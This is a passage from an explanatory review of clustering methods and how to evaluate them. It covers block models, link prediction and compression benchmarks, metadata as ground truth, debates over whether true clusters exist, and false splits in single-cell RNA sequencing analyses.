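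The two prediction tests covered only 11 methods, because the others often failed to converge, ran too slowly or nearly duplicated another method. Some of the 11 use a degree-corrected block model, in which a node's chance of a link depends on both its group and its number of links. This stops the model from grouping nodes just because they have many links.

| Method | Link prediction | Link description | Verdict |
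|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-corrected block model, shortest description | Very good | Moderate | Fits well |
| Newman and Reinert's Bayesian block model | Very good | Moderate | Fits well |
| Modularity (two versions) | Poor | Good | Overfits |
| Infomap | Moderate | Moderate | Overfits |
| Spectral clustering | Moderate | Moderate | Uneven |
| Ordinary block model, shortest description | Good | Poor | Underfits |
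| Modularity, consensus of many partitions | Poor | Poor | Underfits |

Of the remaining three, two Bayesian block models with heavier penalties underfitted modestly, and a degree-corrected version of Newman and Reinert's method overfitted modestly.

The verdicts involve some judgement. Infomap and spectral clustering have the same ratings but different verdicts, and the ordinary block model's ratings match the stated rule for a good fit. The ranking also depends on the rule that turns groups into scores for links. In the main test, each method used its own scoring rule, and the degree-corrected block model with the shortest description did best. When Ghasemian and colleagues scored every method's groups with the rule from the triangle example, that model did much worse, and Newman and Reinert's method did best by a clear margin. The degree-corrected model's first place in the main test therefore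 came partly from its scoring rule.

Nearly all the methods did similarly well on social networks, where links mostly fall inside groups. Results varied most on economic, information and biological networks. Of the 122 economic networks, 111 are bipartite, meaning they have two kinds of node, such as buyers and sellers, and links only between the two kinds. Spectral clustering and the degree-corrected version of Newman and Reinert's method did little better than guessing on the economic networks as a whole, but they were among the best on the 11 that aren't bipartite. The poor results on economic networks may therefore have more to do with bipartite structure than with economics.

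Each method was among the best predictors for some network at some share of hidden links, where "best" included any method within 0.05 of the highest AUC. This margin weakens the result as evidence that the methods specialise.

### Combining 203 predictors

If methods make different mistakes, a combination should beat each of them. *Stacking Models for Nearly Optimal Link Prediction in Complex Networks* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 203 predictors on 548 networks. The predictors include simple counts, such as how many neighbours two nodes share, and scores from community detection methods and algorithms that give nodes coordinates.

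They hid 20% of each network's links for the final test. They then hid 20% of the remaining links and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to recognise those links from the predictors' scores.

| | AUC | Share of predicted links that were real | Share of hidden links found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best combination | 0.87 | 48% | 35% |
| Best single method | 0.84 | 13% | 78% |
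| Average of simple counts and community detection methods | 0.63 | 9% | 55% |

The best single method was again the degree-corrected block model with the shortest description. The combination made fewer false predictions but found fewer than half as many of the hidden links.

The gain in AUC shows that the best single method misses some patterns that other predictors detect. The gain is small, though, so one general model already captures most of what the whole collection can predict. About 30 predictors were enough to reach full accuracy. The type of network mattered more than the choice between the best combination and the best single method. The highest average AUC was 0.98 on social networks but only 0.83 on biological and technological ones.

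The evidence for the title's "nearly optimal" comes mainly from artificial networks generated by degree-corrected block models, for which one can calculate the highest possible AUC. The best combination of methods fell 0.04 short of that maximum, and the best single method fell 0.07 short. Nobody knows the maximum for the real networks.

Combining predictors works here because link prediction has labelled examples. Each hidden link is a pair of nodes with a known answer, so the random forest can learn which predictors are reliable on a particular network. Pairs of nodes aren't labelled by whether they belong to the same group, so the same procedure can't learn which partition is reliable. The random forest also doesn't return a partition.

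### A high AUC without any groups

A method can also predict links well without finding groups. A node with 50 links appears 50 times in the list of links, so hidden links tend to join nodes with many links, while randomly chosen non-links mostly join nodes with few. In *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024) scored each pair of nodes by multiplying their numbers of links. This method had an average AUC of 0.83 across 90 networks and ranked 13th of 26 methods.

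They also show how the bias grows with the spread of the degrees. If the logarithm of the degree follows a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and linked nodes' degrees are otherwise unrelated, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi(\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(\sigma)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 1$, the AUC is 0.84. When Aiyappa and colleagues chose non-links whose nodes had as many links as those in the hidden links, the multiplication rule fell to 0.54 and came last.

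The 16-method comparison used randomly chosen non-links, so this bias may have affected its AUCs. The bias doesn't explain the whole ranking, however, because Newman and Reinert's method predicted links better without degree correction than with it.

### Compressing 509 networks

Compression tests use the whole network, without hiding any of it. Peixoto and Kirkley calculated description lengths for 509 networks under four block models and under the implicit models of modularity and Infomap. For comparison, they used two models without groups: the Erdős–Rényi random graph and the configuration model, which fixes each node's number of links and is otherwise random.

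| Model | Compared with | Share of networks it compressed at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | Infomap | 38% |
| Configuration model | Modularity | 45% |
| Configuration model | Infomap | 60% |
| Best block model | Modularity | 96% |
| Best block model | Infomap | 97% |

Peixoto gives the same figures in a 2024 account of the version published in *Physical Review E*. The "best block model" is whichever of the four did best on each network. Choosing it this way gives little unfair advantage, because telling the receiver which model to use takes only 2 bits.

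When a model without groups gives a shorter description, the reported groups may reflect chance patterns in the links. Compared with the partitions that gave the shortest descriptions, Infomap usually found too many groups. Modularity found too many in some networks and too few in a somewhat larger number. The 16-method comparison concluded that modularity overfits, not that it also underfits, but it used smaller networks, where the resolution limit has less effect.

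Most of the networks on which modularity or Infomap won were small. A flexible model needs extra bits for its parameters, which a small network may not repay, and the approximations in the calculation also slightly favour the two specialised methods. Peixoto and Kirkley give three examples, converted here to bits:

| Network | Winner | Winner's description | Best block model's description | Adjusted mutual information between the partitions |
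|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streets of Cairo | Infomap | 19,945 | 20,454 | 0.78 |
| High-school friendships | Modularity | 6,670 | 6,690 | 0.65 |
| American college football | Infomap | 2,134 | 2,500 | 0.94 |

Peixoto describes such wins as usually marginal, but Infomap's description of the football network is 15% shorter. The two partitions of that network are almost the same. In the friendship network, the descriptions differ in length by only 0.3%, but the partitions differ much more. The difference in description length is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the partitions differ.

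### Bits that have nothing to do with groups

Much of a description's length can come from parts of the model unrelated to the groups. Suppose a network has 1,000 nodes and 2,500 links. If Bob and Alice give every pair a link probability of 1/2, the message takes 499,500 bits. If Bob first sends the number of links, the total falls to about 22,700 bits, even though the model has no groups.

This is why Peixoto and Kirkley's implicit models include the number of links. They acknowledge that one could keep adding such features, but argue that every model could be given them on equal terms. Even then, a feature could improve some models more than others. For example, a feature that makes triangles more common would most help models that rarely generate triangles, so it could change which model performs best.

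### When prediction and compression disagree

*Consistencies and inconsistencies between model selection and link prediction in networks* (2017) compared the two tests using variants of the stochastic block model. The model that predicted links best usually also compressed the network most, but not always.

Link prediction and compression can disagree partly because hiding links to test prediction removes evidence about the groups. Suppose a large network has two equal groups, a mean degree of 10, and 67% of its links inside groups. The Kesten–Stigum threshold is 66%, so the groups are detectable. Hiding a fifth of the links lowers the mean degree to 8 and raises the threshold to 68%, so the groups become undetectable, however many nodes the network has. Peixoto and Kirkley add that choosing models by link prediction tends to favour overfitting, and they consider compression the more definitive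 test because it uses all the data.

### Groups that compress well but are in pieces

The partition with the shortest description may not contain what a user would call communities. Vu-Le and colleagues fitted five block models to 74 real non-bipartite networks and checked whether the members of each group were connected through links inside the group. On average, 62% to 76% of a network's groups were split into two or more disconnected pieces, depending on the model. For the two nested models, the figures were 68% and 72%.

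A disconnected group is acceptable in a bipartite network, where buyers, for example, never link to each other. In other networks too, a block model defines a group by how its members link to every group, so it can put two separate sets of nodes together if they have the same pattern of links. But someone looking for circles of friends would not want a circle in which some members have no path to the others.

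*Improved Community Detection using Stochastic Block Models* traces part of the effect to the prior on the number of links between each pair of groups. It takes 71 networks for which the ordinary degree-corrected model gave the shortest description, and splits every disconnected group into its connected pieces. On a network called "linux", the split cut more than half the length of the part of the message that describes the links given the groups. But the part that lists the link counts grew from 5% of the message to 72%, and the whole message more than doubled in length. Without that part, the connected groups would have had the shorter description in 59 of the 71 networks. The nested model gives these counts shorter descriptions and still returns mostly disconnected groups, so this prior can't be the only cause.

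Vazquez (2026), in *The number of communities in real networks grows as a power law*, fitted the ordinary degree-corrected model to networks of many sizes and found that the number of groups grows as a power law of network size. The same prior could account for part of that pattern, because it limits the ordinary model to roughly $\sqrt{N}$ groups. Repeating the analysis with the nested model would help to show how much of the pattern comes from this limit.

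### General priors and kinds of network

Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and Clauset conclude that the best method depends on context, as the no free lunch theorem would predict. Peixoto and Kirkley conclude that general models perform best on almost all networks, and that the theorem's uniform average is irrelevant to networks with structure. Their results conflict less than these conclusions do, since both studies found that block models that penalise complexity did best overall and that more specialised methods did better on some networks.

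This evidence favours a general block model for users who know little about how their network arose. The general model compressed the network at least as well as either specialised method in about 96% of cases, and the specialised methods often did worse than a model without groups. The 16-method comparison also left out the nested model, which Peixoto and Kirkley expect to predict links better than the block models it included.

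The choice of block model still depends on the kind of network. On transport networks, a degree-corrected planted partition model, which lets each group have its own rate of internal links but assumes a single rate for links between groups, gave the shortest description more often than the more flexible nested model did. This is evidence against always choosing the most flexible prior, but it doesn't support modularity or Infomap.

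A model that wins such a comparison can still be inaccurate. *Systematic assessment of the quality of fit of the stochastic block model* (2022) fitted this block model to 275 real networks, generated new networks from each fit, and compared their properties with those of the original network. The model described most of the networks accurately, but not all.

The percentages also depend on which networks people have collected and shared. Peixoto and Kirkley drew their 509 networks from Netzschleuder, a repository that Peixoto created. Vu-Le and colleagues and Vazquez used the same repository, so the studies' samples aren't independent. The averages also depend on the mix of fields. In the study that combined predictors, the best average AUC was 0.98 for social networks and 0.83 for biological ones. For someone who studies railways, the results for transport networks are therefore more relevant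 than the 96% for the whole collection.

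## Comparisons with recorded labels and human purposes

Link prediction and compression use only a network's links. Many real networks also come with metadata (recorded attributes of the nodes, such as a person's office or school), and researchers often treat one of these attributes as the correct partition. Pizzorno (2026) notes in *Quality, Stability, and Selection* that the "ground truth" supplied with a real network is almost always metadata. If a method's partition closely matches an attribute, the attribute is probably related to the links, but a poor match is harder to interpret.

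### Four reasons for a mismatch

Peel and colleagues list four possible reasons:

- The attribute is irrelevant to the links. In nine networks of malaria parasite genes, grouping the genes by the parasite they came from explained the links significantly better than a random grouping in only one network.
- The attribute and the partition reflect different aspects of the network. School friendships, for example, can follow both age and ethnicity.
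- The network has no groups, or too few links to reveal them.
- The method did badly.

When clusters don't match the recorded labels, most studies attribute the mismatch to the method without checking other explanations. The labels can also be wrong. For example, the labels in a widely used network of American college football games came from a different season than the games.

Outside network data, too, recorded labels can describe a different aspect of the data from the one a clustering method uses. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, discuss labels that record which of three large collections an image came from. In earlier work, a neural network trained on these labels identified the right collection for 84.7% of images, compared with 45.4% for human experts. But when Saleknia and Sabokrou clustered images from such collections by content, the clusters matched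 the collections little better than chance. They attribute much of the trained network's success to traces of the images' original resolution. The labels therefore reflect a real difference between the files, but clustering by content should not be expected to recover it.

A close match between clusters and recorded labels can also mislead. In a network of political blogs, many methods recover the liberal and conservative camps, and researchers have counted this as success. Peel and colleagues point out that splitting both camps into subgroups describes the links between blogs better. Researchers overlooked these subgroups partly because the labels fitted a simple explanation so well.

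### The karate club

The most famous test network has 34 members of a university karate club and 78 links between them. Wayne Zachary published it in 1977, after a dispute had split the club into one faction around the instructor and another around the president. Researchers usually treat the factions as the correct partition.

A block model can score any partition by its entropy, which is the number of bits needed to send the links to someone who already knows the groups and the link rates. If there are $N$ pairs of nodes between two groups, and a share $p$ of them are linked, those pairs take

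$$N\,\big[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big]$$

bits. The entropy is the sum over all pairs of groups, including each group paired with itself. For the karate club, it is 326 bits with everyone in one group and 286 bits with the two factions. If the five members with the most links form one group and the other 29 form another, it falls to 259 bits. These leaders have links to 37% of the followers on average, whereas only 5% of the pairs of followers are linked.

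The degree-corrected block model already allows some members to have more links than others, so separating the leaders explains little more:

| Bits saved compared with a single group | Plain block model | Degree-corrected block model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders and followers | 68 | 11 |
| Factions | 40 | 32 |

These savings do not include the bits needed to send the partition. Peel and colleagues likewise find that both splits are local optima under both models. The split into leaders and followers scores better under the plain model, while the split into factions scores better under the degree-corrected one.

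A researcher who judges the models by how well they match the factions would conclude that the degree-corrected model is better. If Zachary had recorded only which four members were officers of the club, the researcher might have preferred the plain model, even though the links and the process that produced them would be the same.

The faction labels also reflect a decision that had little to do with friendship. One member supported the president and had more ties to the president's group, but joined the instructor's faction because he was two weeks away from his black belt exam and would otherwise have had to start again as a novice. Most methods put him with the president's supporters, which matches his friendships and his opinion but counts as an error against the labels.

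### The law firm

Zachary's data don't include alternative labels for leaders and followers, but a study of 71 lawyers at a corporate law firm recorded five attributes of each lawyer. It also recorded three networks: who asked whom for advice, who worked together, and who were friends.

To test each attribute, Peel and colleagues group the lawyers by it and compute the entropy. They then shuffle the labels among the lawyers many times and recompute the entropy each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an entropy at least as low as the original. Shuffling leaves the links and group sizes unchanged, so a low p-value is evidence that the attribute is related to the links. It doesn't show that the relationship is strong, or that community detection would find the same groups. In artificial networks, the test could detect a relevant attribute even when the planted groups were too weak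 for any method to find from the links alone.

Each cell gives the p-value under the plain model, then under the degree-corrected model:

| Attribute | Friendship | Working together | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | < 0.000001, < 0.000001 | < 0.000001, < 0.000001 | < 0.000001, < 0.000001 |
| Status in the firm | < 0.000001, < 0.000001 | < 0.001, < 0.000001 | < 0.000001, < 0.000001 |
| Type of law | 0.033, 0.002 | < 0.000001, < 0.000001 | < 0.000001, < 0.000001 |
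| Gender | 0.034, 0.001 | 0.094, 0.842 | 0.010, 0.205 |
| Law school | 0.134, 0.094 | 0.922, 0.938 | 0.205, 0.328 |

Office, status and type of law each help to explain all three networks, so none of them can be singled out as the correct partition. Whether a label is significant also depends on the model. Gender is related to the advice network under the plain model but not under the degree-corrected one, while degree correction strengthens the evidence that gender is related to friendship. Law school has a p-value of 0.014 for the friendship network under another version of the degree-corrected model.

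Mangold and Roth (2023), in *Quantifying metadata relevance to network block structure using description length*, measure how strong the relationship is. With $\Sigma$ for description length, their measure is

$$\gamma = \frac{\Sigma_{\text{attribute}}-\Sigma_{\text{best}}}{\Sigma_{\text{shuffled}}-\Sigma_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $\Sigma_{\text{best}}$ is the length under the best partition found, and $\Sigma_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the length below which only 1% of shuffled labels fall. A value of 0 means the attribute describes the network as well as the best partition does, and a value of 1 or more means the attribute is irrelevant. Type of law was the attribute most strongly related to advice, and status was the one most strongly related to friendship. Office was highly relevant to all three networks, while gender and law school were relevant to none.

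This contradicts another result from Peel and colleagues, who started from the partition given by an attribute and gradually let lawyers move to other groups until they reached the best partition. The process stopped at a different local optimum on the way when it started from office, but not when it started from law school. They concluded that law school is more closely associated with the large-scale structure of the friendship network than office is. Mangold and Roth's result seems more reliable, because a partition unrelated to the links could also reach the best one without stopping, and the entropy test gives little evidence that law school matters for friendship.

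The attributes also give only a few of the many ways to divide the firm. In *Finite-state parameter space maps for pruning partitions in modularity-based community detection*, a million runs of Louvain on the three networks together, at different parameter settings, produced 211,219 distinct partitions. Of these, 152 had the highest score at one or more settings.

### Large networks and their metadata

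Hric, Darst and Fortunato (2014), in *Community detection in networks: Structural communities versus ground truth*, compared the output of popular methods with metadata on many networks, some with millions of nodes. The level of agreement depended more on the network than on the method. The methods matched the metadata fairly well on the karate club and other standard small test networks. On the large networks, normalized mutual information rarely exceeded 0.3, and on some it was below 0.1. The main exception was a network of Amazon products, which has many levels of product categories.

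On a network of internet systems labelled by country, Louvain found a partition with a modularity of 0.52, while the division by country has a modularity of 0.38, so a poor search doesn't explain these results. Hric and colleagues suggest either that the methods look for the wrong kind of group or that the links alone don't contain enough information to recover the metadata.

*Structure and inference in annotated networks* (Newman and Clauset, 2016) offers another explanation. A network can have several good divisions, and a method may return one that doesn't match the recorded attribute. The paper uses a degree-corrected block model in which a node's prior probability of belonging to each group depends on its label. The algorithm learns these probabilities from the network, and if the labels are unrelated to any good division, it effectively ignores them.

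They applied it to friendships among 795 students at an American high school and the middle school that feeds it, asking for two groups each time:

| Labels supplied | Groups found | Match with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| School grade | Middle school and high school | 0.881 |
| Ethnicity | Mostly black and mostly white students | 0.820 |
| Gender | White high-school students and everyone else | 0.003 |

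The gender result shows that the algorithm doesn't simply copy the labels it receives. By contrast, *Mapping nonlocal relationships between metadata and network structure* describes a version of Infomap in which the user sets how much an attribute counts. With enough weight on gender, this version separated the men and women in the law firm's friendship network almost completely. That partition depends partly on the chosen weight, so it isn't good evidence that the lawyers' friendships follow gender.

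Newman and Clauset also re-examined the internet network, dividing it into five groups. Without labels, different runs scored between 0.398 and 0.626 for how well the groups matched the countries. With countries as labels, the score was 0.870. This supports their explanation, but the score overstates the match for two reasons. The countries were both an input and the standard of success. The score also measures how well a system's country predicts its group, so five groups made up of whole countries would score 1, although the network has 173 countries.

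Fortunato and Hric report that metadata are significantly related to the links in many data sets, but the relationship is usually more complex than one group per label. Some labels appear essentially random.

Comparisons with labels also depend on how researchers choose each method's settings. Hric and colleagues used the level of each method's output that best matched the metadata, which a user without labels couldn't do. Pizzorno found that, on one set of artificial networks, the same method could score below, level with or above a simple baseline, depending on the rule for choosing settings. Scores that don't need labels can also mislead. The overlapping version of modularity that Pizzorno tested always scored some partition with fewer groups above the planted one. Repeated runs could agree almost perfectly when accuracy was zero, because a method that finds nothing can return the same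 answer every time.

### Benchmarks with several correct answers

Some clustering benchmarks allow for more than one correct partition. *A framework for benchmarking clustering algorithms* (2022) describes a collection of data sets to which experts assigned reference partitions. If a data set has several, a method receives its highest score against any of them. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) uses 57 of these data sets, eight of which have two or more reference partitions.

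A benchmark of this kind could accept both left/right and top/bottom as correct splits of the rectangle's four corners. K-means would then get a perfect score whether the width was in feet or in yards. This is a fairer test of the method, but it doesn't help a user who wants the left/right split decide which units to use. Extra reference partitions also make it more likely that a method will match one by chance.

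Most benchmarks still have a single set of class labels. Zhang, Zhong and Yuan (2019), in *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms*, warn that labels meant for classification can give misleading results when used to evaluate clustering. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) adds that a clustering that differs from the known classes may be more scientifically interesting than one that reproduces them.

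*ClusBench* (Hofmeyr, 2026) removes data sets with unsuitable labels. Hofmeyr generated batches of ten artificial data sets from each of more than 200 labelled ones and ran eight versions of agglomerative clustering on them. Hofmeyr kept a batch if at least one version, given the best number of groups, had an average score above 0.04 on the adjusted Rand index or adjusted mutual information. The final collection has 278 batches. The threshold is low, but the filter can still remove data whose classes only a very different method could find. The generator also moves many points towards the average of their nearest neighbours, which clears the space between dense regions. This may favour methods that look for such regions.

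### Whether true clusters exist

If several partitions of the same data are defensible, it isn't obvious that any of them is the true one. Hennig argues that what counts as a true cluster depends on the context and the aim. In *Clustering: Science or Art?* (2012), Ulrike von Luxburg, Robert Williamson and Isabelle Guyon similarly argue that nobody can judge a clustering method without knowing what the user wants to do with the result.

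Social class illustrates this view. Marx defined classes by ownership of the means of production, but a sociologist can also define them by occupation, education, wealth or social contact. These are all real differences between people, and the choice of variables determines which classes an analysis can find. Whether to treat the two concentric rings that k-means fails to separate as groups also depends on the aim. Hennig points out that the largest distances in such data are between points on the outer ring, so someone who needs all members of a group to be close together has a reason not to treat that ring as a group.

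Realists hold that some groupings reflect how the data arose, so claims about them can be false. Their strongest example is data with no groups. Maximizing modularity in a random network of 200 nodes produces about seven groups, which might be useful for drawing the network. But whatever the researcher's purpose, it is false to say that nodes in the same group are more likely to form links, and new links from the same source wouldn't follow the groups.

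Biological species seem to be groups that realists can define without mentioning anyone's purpose. *Specieslike clusters based on identical ancestor points* (2026) proposes a definition based on ancestry to make species less subjective. However, any organism by itself meets the definition. Counting only the largest sets that meet it would avoid this problem but could leave some organisms without a species, so the definition needs further conditions.

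Hennig accepts that reality limits which categories work, and distinguishes "realist" aims, such as finding species, from "constructive" ones, such as dividing a market for convenience. But even with a realist aim, researchers must decide which real structure they want. For example, the difference between men and women is real but may not appear at all in the answers to an attitude survey.

Realists can reply that many purposes depend on the truth. For example, a doctor who chooses treatments by disease subtype needs the subtypes to respond differently to those treatments. Realists can also accept that the law firm has several real divisions. If the lawyers' links depend on office, status and type of law together, a complete account would include all three. Hennig could agree and still point out that anyone who wants one partition into a few groups has to choose among the three.

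The school network supports part of each view. A researcher's purpose can decide between a division by grade and one by ethnicity, because both fit the friendships well, but it can't make a division by gender fit. The remaining disagreement is whether one real division can be more fundamental than another. A realist might choose the one that gives the shortest description, but the karate club shows that the ranking can depend on whether the model corrects for the number of links each member has.

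### Stating the criterion in words

In some recent image clustering systems, users state their purpose directly. Suppose someone has photographs of a red running shoe, a red football boot, a blue running shoe and a blue football boot. Like the corners of the rectangle, they can be grouped in two sensible ways, by colour or by sport, and the photographs alone don't determine which matters more.

The system in *Universal Guideline-Driven Image Clustering via a Hybrid LLM Agent* (2026) lets the user write "group by color" or ask for athletic shoes sorted by brand and intended activity. A language model that accepts images writes captions focused on the requested features, and a second model converts the captions into coordinates for comparing the images. In the similar task set by *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search* (2025), a system has to divide unlabelled images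 into $k$ groups according to one written request, without labelled examples or a distance measure from the user. *Language-Assisted Image Clustering Guided by Discriminative Relational Signals and Adaptive Semantic Centers* (2026) describes two earlier systems, IC|TC and Multi-Sub, that also let users control the result through text.

These systems put part of the prior in a sentence anyone can read. A colleague can see that the criterion was colour and object to it, which is harder when the criterion is implicit in how a variable was scaled. Hennig argues that this kind of transparency, rather than a unique answer, makes clustering scientific.

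An instruction such as "group by color" supplies only part of the prior. It doesn't specify whether navy and sky blue belong together or where to put a shoe that is half red and half blue. The language model settles such cases using what it learned in training, so two models could follow the same instruction and return different partitions. The criterion may not determine the number of groups either.

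Grouping data as instructed also does not test whether the groups exist. Newman and Clauset's algorithm could reject gender because it compared the labels with the links. An image system that always returns the requested groups provides no such check, so a user who asks for photographs sorted by mood could get several groups even if the mood hardly varies.

Researchers can also state a criterion for a network and test it. *Community Detection with the Canonical Ensemble* (2026) recommends proposing a specific structure, based on metadata or earlier exploration, and comparing the observed network with random networks from a null model. The null model is then an explicit assumption about which patterns need no further explanation. The choice of null model matters because a known attribute can hide an unknown one, as *Block-corrected Modularity for Community Detection* (2025) explains using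 citation networks. If papers mostly cite others in their own field, a standard method may just return the fields. A researcher looking for schools of thought within them would need a null model that already includes the fields, and could then find that the remaining citations don't follow the proposed schools.

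## Clustering in biology and medicine

In biology and medicine, researchers often treat a partition as a claim about nature, such as that a tissue contains a certain type of cell or that a disease has a certain number of subtypes. Others can test the claim on new patients or with measurements not used to form the groups.

### From gene counts to cell types

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene in thousands of individual cells. The counts come without cell-type labels, so biologists cluster the cells and treat each cluster as a possible type. The usual procedure has four steps, and each one adds an assumption:

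| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Keep the genes that vary more than expected | The extra variation comes from differences between cell types |
| Use principal component analysis to replace those genes with a few dozen coordinates, along which the cells vary most | Cell types differ in the directions of greatest variation |
| Link each cell to a fixed number of nearest neighbours | Cells that are close in these coordinates are biologically similar, and one number of neighbours suits every type |
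| Maximise modularity at a chosen resolution | Groups have similar sizes and densities, and the user knows roughly how large they are |

The first two steps can remove a rare cell type before the clustering starts. Suppose a gene's average activity differs by $D$ between one type and all other cells. This difference adds $D^2/4$ to the gene's variance if the type makes up half of the cells, but only about $D^2/100$ if it makes up 1%, so the gene is much less likely to be kept when the type is rare. The last step is also biased against rare types. Sant, Mucke and Corces (2025), in *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data*, note that modularity-based methods often do best when clusters are similar in size, as modularity's implicit model would predict.

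Changing the settings can change the biological conclusion. Yousef, Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Label-free multi-metric pipeline for reproducible clustering*, clustered 56,279 cells from mouse retinas and got between 20 and 41 clusters as they raised the resolution from 0.2 to 1.0. In one test, they found no reproducible subtypes of rod cells with two methods of normalising the counts, but found four with a third. Sant and colleagues observe that users often try several resolutions and keep the result that matches their intuition. The users' knowledge of biology then acts as an unrecorded part of the prior.

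### Marker genes for types that don't exist

After clustering, biologists usually look for marker genes, which are more active in one cluster than in the others. They do this with the same cells that defined the clusters, a practice known as double dipping. Chen and Witten showed that when k-means splits data from a single Gaussian distribution, an ordinary test still yields significant differences between the clusters. In gene expression data, this mistake produces a list of named genes, which can look like independent evidence for a new cell type.

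*ClusterDE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this with a synthetic control that contains only one cell type. Running the same analysis on the control shows how large the differences between clusters can get when all the cells are of one type.

DenAdel, Ramseier and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial variables help to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA sequencing*, add fake genes to the real data. In the preprint, they give every real gene a fake counterpart with a similar distribution but no connection to any cell type. The real and fake genes go through the clustering and the tests together. If no real gene separates two clusters clearly better than the fake ones do, the program reclusters the cells into fewer groups.

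Both corrections need a model of how cells of one type vary. If cells of the same type vary along a continuous range, such as maturity, many real genes will vary together, and a split along that range may pass the test. DenAdel and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor any other clustering algorithm is suited to continuous variation.

CHOIR, Sant and colleagues' method, starts with too many clusters and tests similar ones in pairs. It trains a classifier to tell two clusters apart, then compares its accuracy with that of classifiers trained on shuffled labels. If the first classifier isn't significantly more accurate, CHOIR merges the clusters. Shuffling doesn't by itself remove double dipping, because two halves of a single cloud are easier to tell apart than two random sets of cells. The evidence for CHOIR is therefore mainly its performance in tests.

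Yousef and colleagues check whether a split persists when the coordinates change. They compute several sets of coordinates for the same cells, either by retraining a neural network or by varying the genes used for principal component analysis. They cluster the cells using each set and accept the split if the adjusted Rand index between the resulting partitions averages at least 0.8.

### Error rates on a single cell type

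These are the results on data with one known population:

| Method | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seurat, a popular program, with default settings | 1 simulated data set | Four clusters |
| The same clustering algorithm with fake genes | The same data set | One cluster |
| CHOIR, SC3 and sc-SHC | 25 simulated data sets | Consistently one cluster |
| CIDR, scCAN, SHARP, SIMLR and Spectrum | The same 25 data sets | Always two or more clusters |
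| Agreement across coordinates, neural network | 20 simulated data sets | No false splits |
| Agreement across coordinates, principal components | The same 20 data sets | No false splits |
| Agreement across coordinates, neural network | 2 real data sets | No splits |
| Agreement across coordinates, principal components | The same 2 real data sets | A split in both |

Finding no false splits in 20 data sets is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. Yousef and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.8 after seeing some of their results. With a threshold of 0.75, the neural-network version would have split five of the 20 simulated populations.

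The two real data sets contained cells from a human kidney cell line and insulin-producing cells from the pancreas. Principal component analysis separated 144 of the 1,936 kidney cells and 34 of the 2,525 pancreatic cells from the rest. Yousef and colleagues couldn't determine whether these small groups were biological or technical. Their simulations leave out several sources of technical variation present in real experiments, so the error rate on real data could be higher.

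A method that never splits the data would pass all of these tests, so it also matters how often a method misses real groups. SC3 and sc-SHC merged some real groups in more complex simulations. On a mixture of 190 cancer cell lines, CHOIR was the only one of six methods that never put two lines in the same cluster.

Tests on annotated tissue gave a different ranking. In mouse limb muscle with six annotated cell types, DenAdel and colleagues found six clusters with their own method (adjusted Rand index with the annotations 0.97) and 16 with CHOIR (0.40). They interpret the extra clusters as false splits, but Sant and colleagues warn that published annotations favour methods similar to the ones that produced them. Extra clusters can also be real. In two cancer cell lines, CHOIR's extra clusters separated dividing cells from non-dividing ones, a distinction that also appeared in larger, independent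 data sets.

Researchers can check such splits with protein measurements. Sant and colleagues clustered 159,827 human blood cells by RNA counts alone, then checked whether the most similar pairs of clusters differed in the level of any surface protein. By this test, CHOIR found the most clusters without making false splits. A protein difference is stronger evidence for a split than a list of marker genes, because the proteins weren't used to form the clusters. But it doesn't show that the clusters are separate types, since two halves of a continuous range would also differ in any protein that varies along it.

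### Islands in a two-dimensional plot

Papers on single cells usually show the clusters in a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE or UMAP, two methods designed to keep similar cells close together. The clusters often look clearly separated in these plots. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that going from hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data, and that the distortion makes such plots counterproductive for exploring biology. They trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. On two measures of how well a plot preserves distances and spread, the elephant plot scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better.

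Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores but objected that they measure only distances. Biologists mostly want to know which cells are similar, and the elephant did much worse at showing this. With t-SNE and UMAP, a cell's neighbours in the plot indicated its type correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and for a plot of the first two principal components. The type labels came from earlier clustering, which could have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, but simulated data with known types led to the same conclusion.

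The reply shows that these plots can separate real cell types, but not that every island is a cell type, because all of the data sets had several types. Lause and colleagues also found that the types looked much better separated in the plots than in the original data. That makes types easier to see, but it could also make a weak division look like a clear gap. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) lists exaggerated differences between clusters as a known fault of these methods. The plot and the clusters usually come from the same coordinates, so their agreement is weak evidence for the clusters. Both sides of the dispute advise against using the plots for quantitative analysis.

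### Stable groups in data with none

Many medical studies support their clusters by showing that the clusters are stable. In consensus clustering, a researcher clusters many random subsets of the samples and records how often each pair of samples ends up in the same cluster. The groups count as stable if most pairs are together nearly always or nearly never.

Data with no groups can pass this test. When k-means is run on 250 random subsets of about 300 simulated samples spread evenly over a disc, each subset containing 80% of the samples, it finds two, three or four apparently stable groups, depending on the number requested. Consensus clustering also divides a single simulated population, whose genes are correlated as they are in real brain tumours, into four groups that look as distinct as four published tumour subtypes. The stability of the published subtypes is therefore poor evidence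 for them, though they may still be real. John, Watson and colleagues (2020) report in *M3C* that the usual version of consensus clustering favours larger numbers of groups and gives many false positives. They propose comparing the results with those from simulated reference data.

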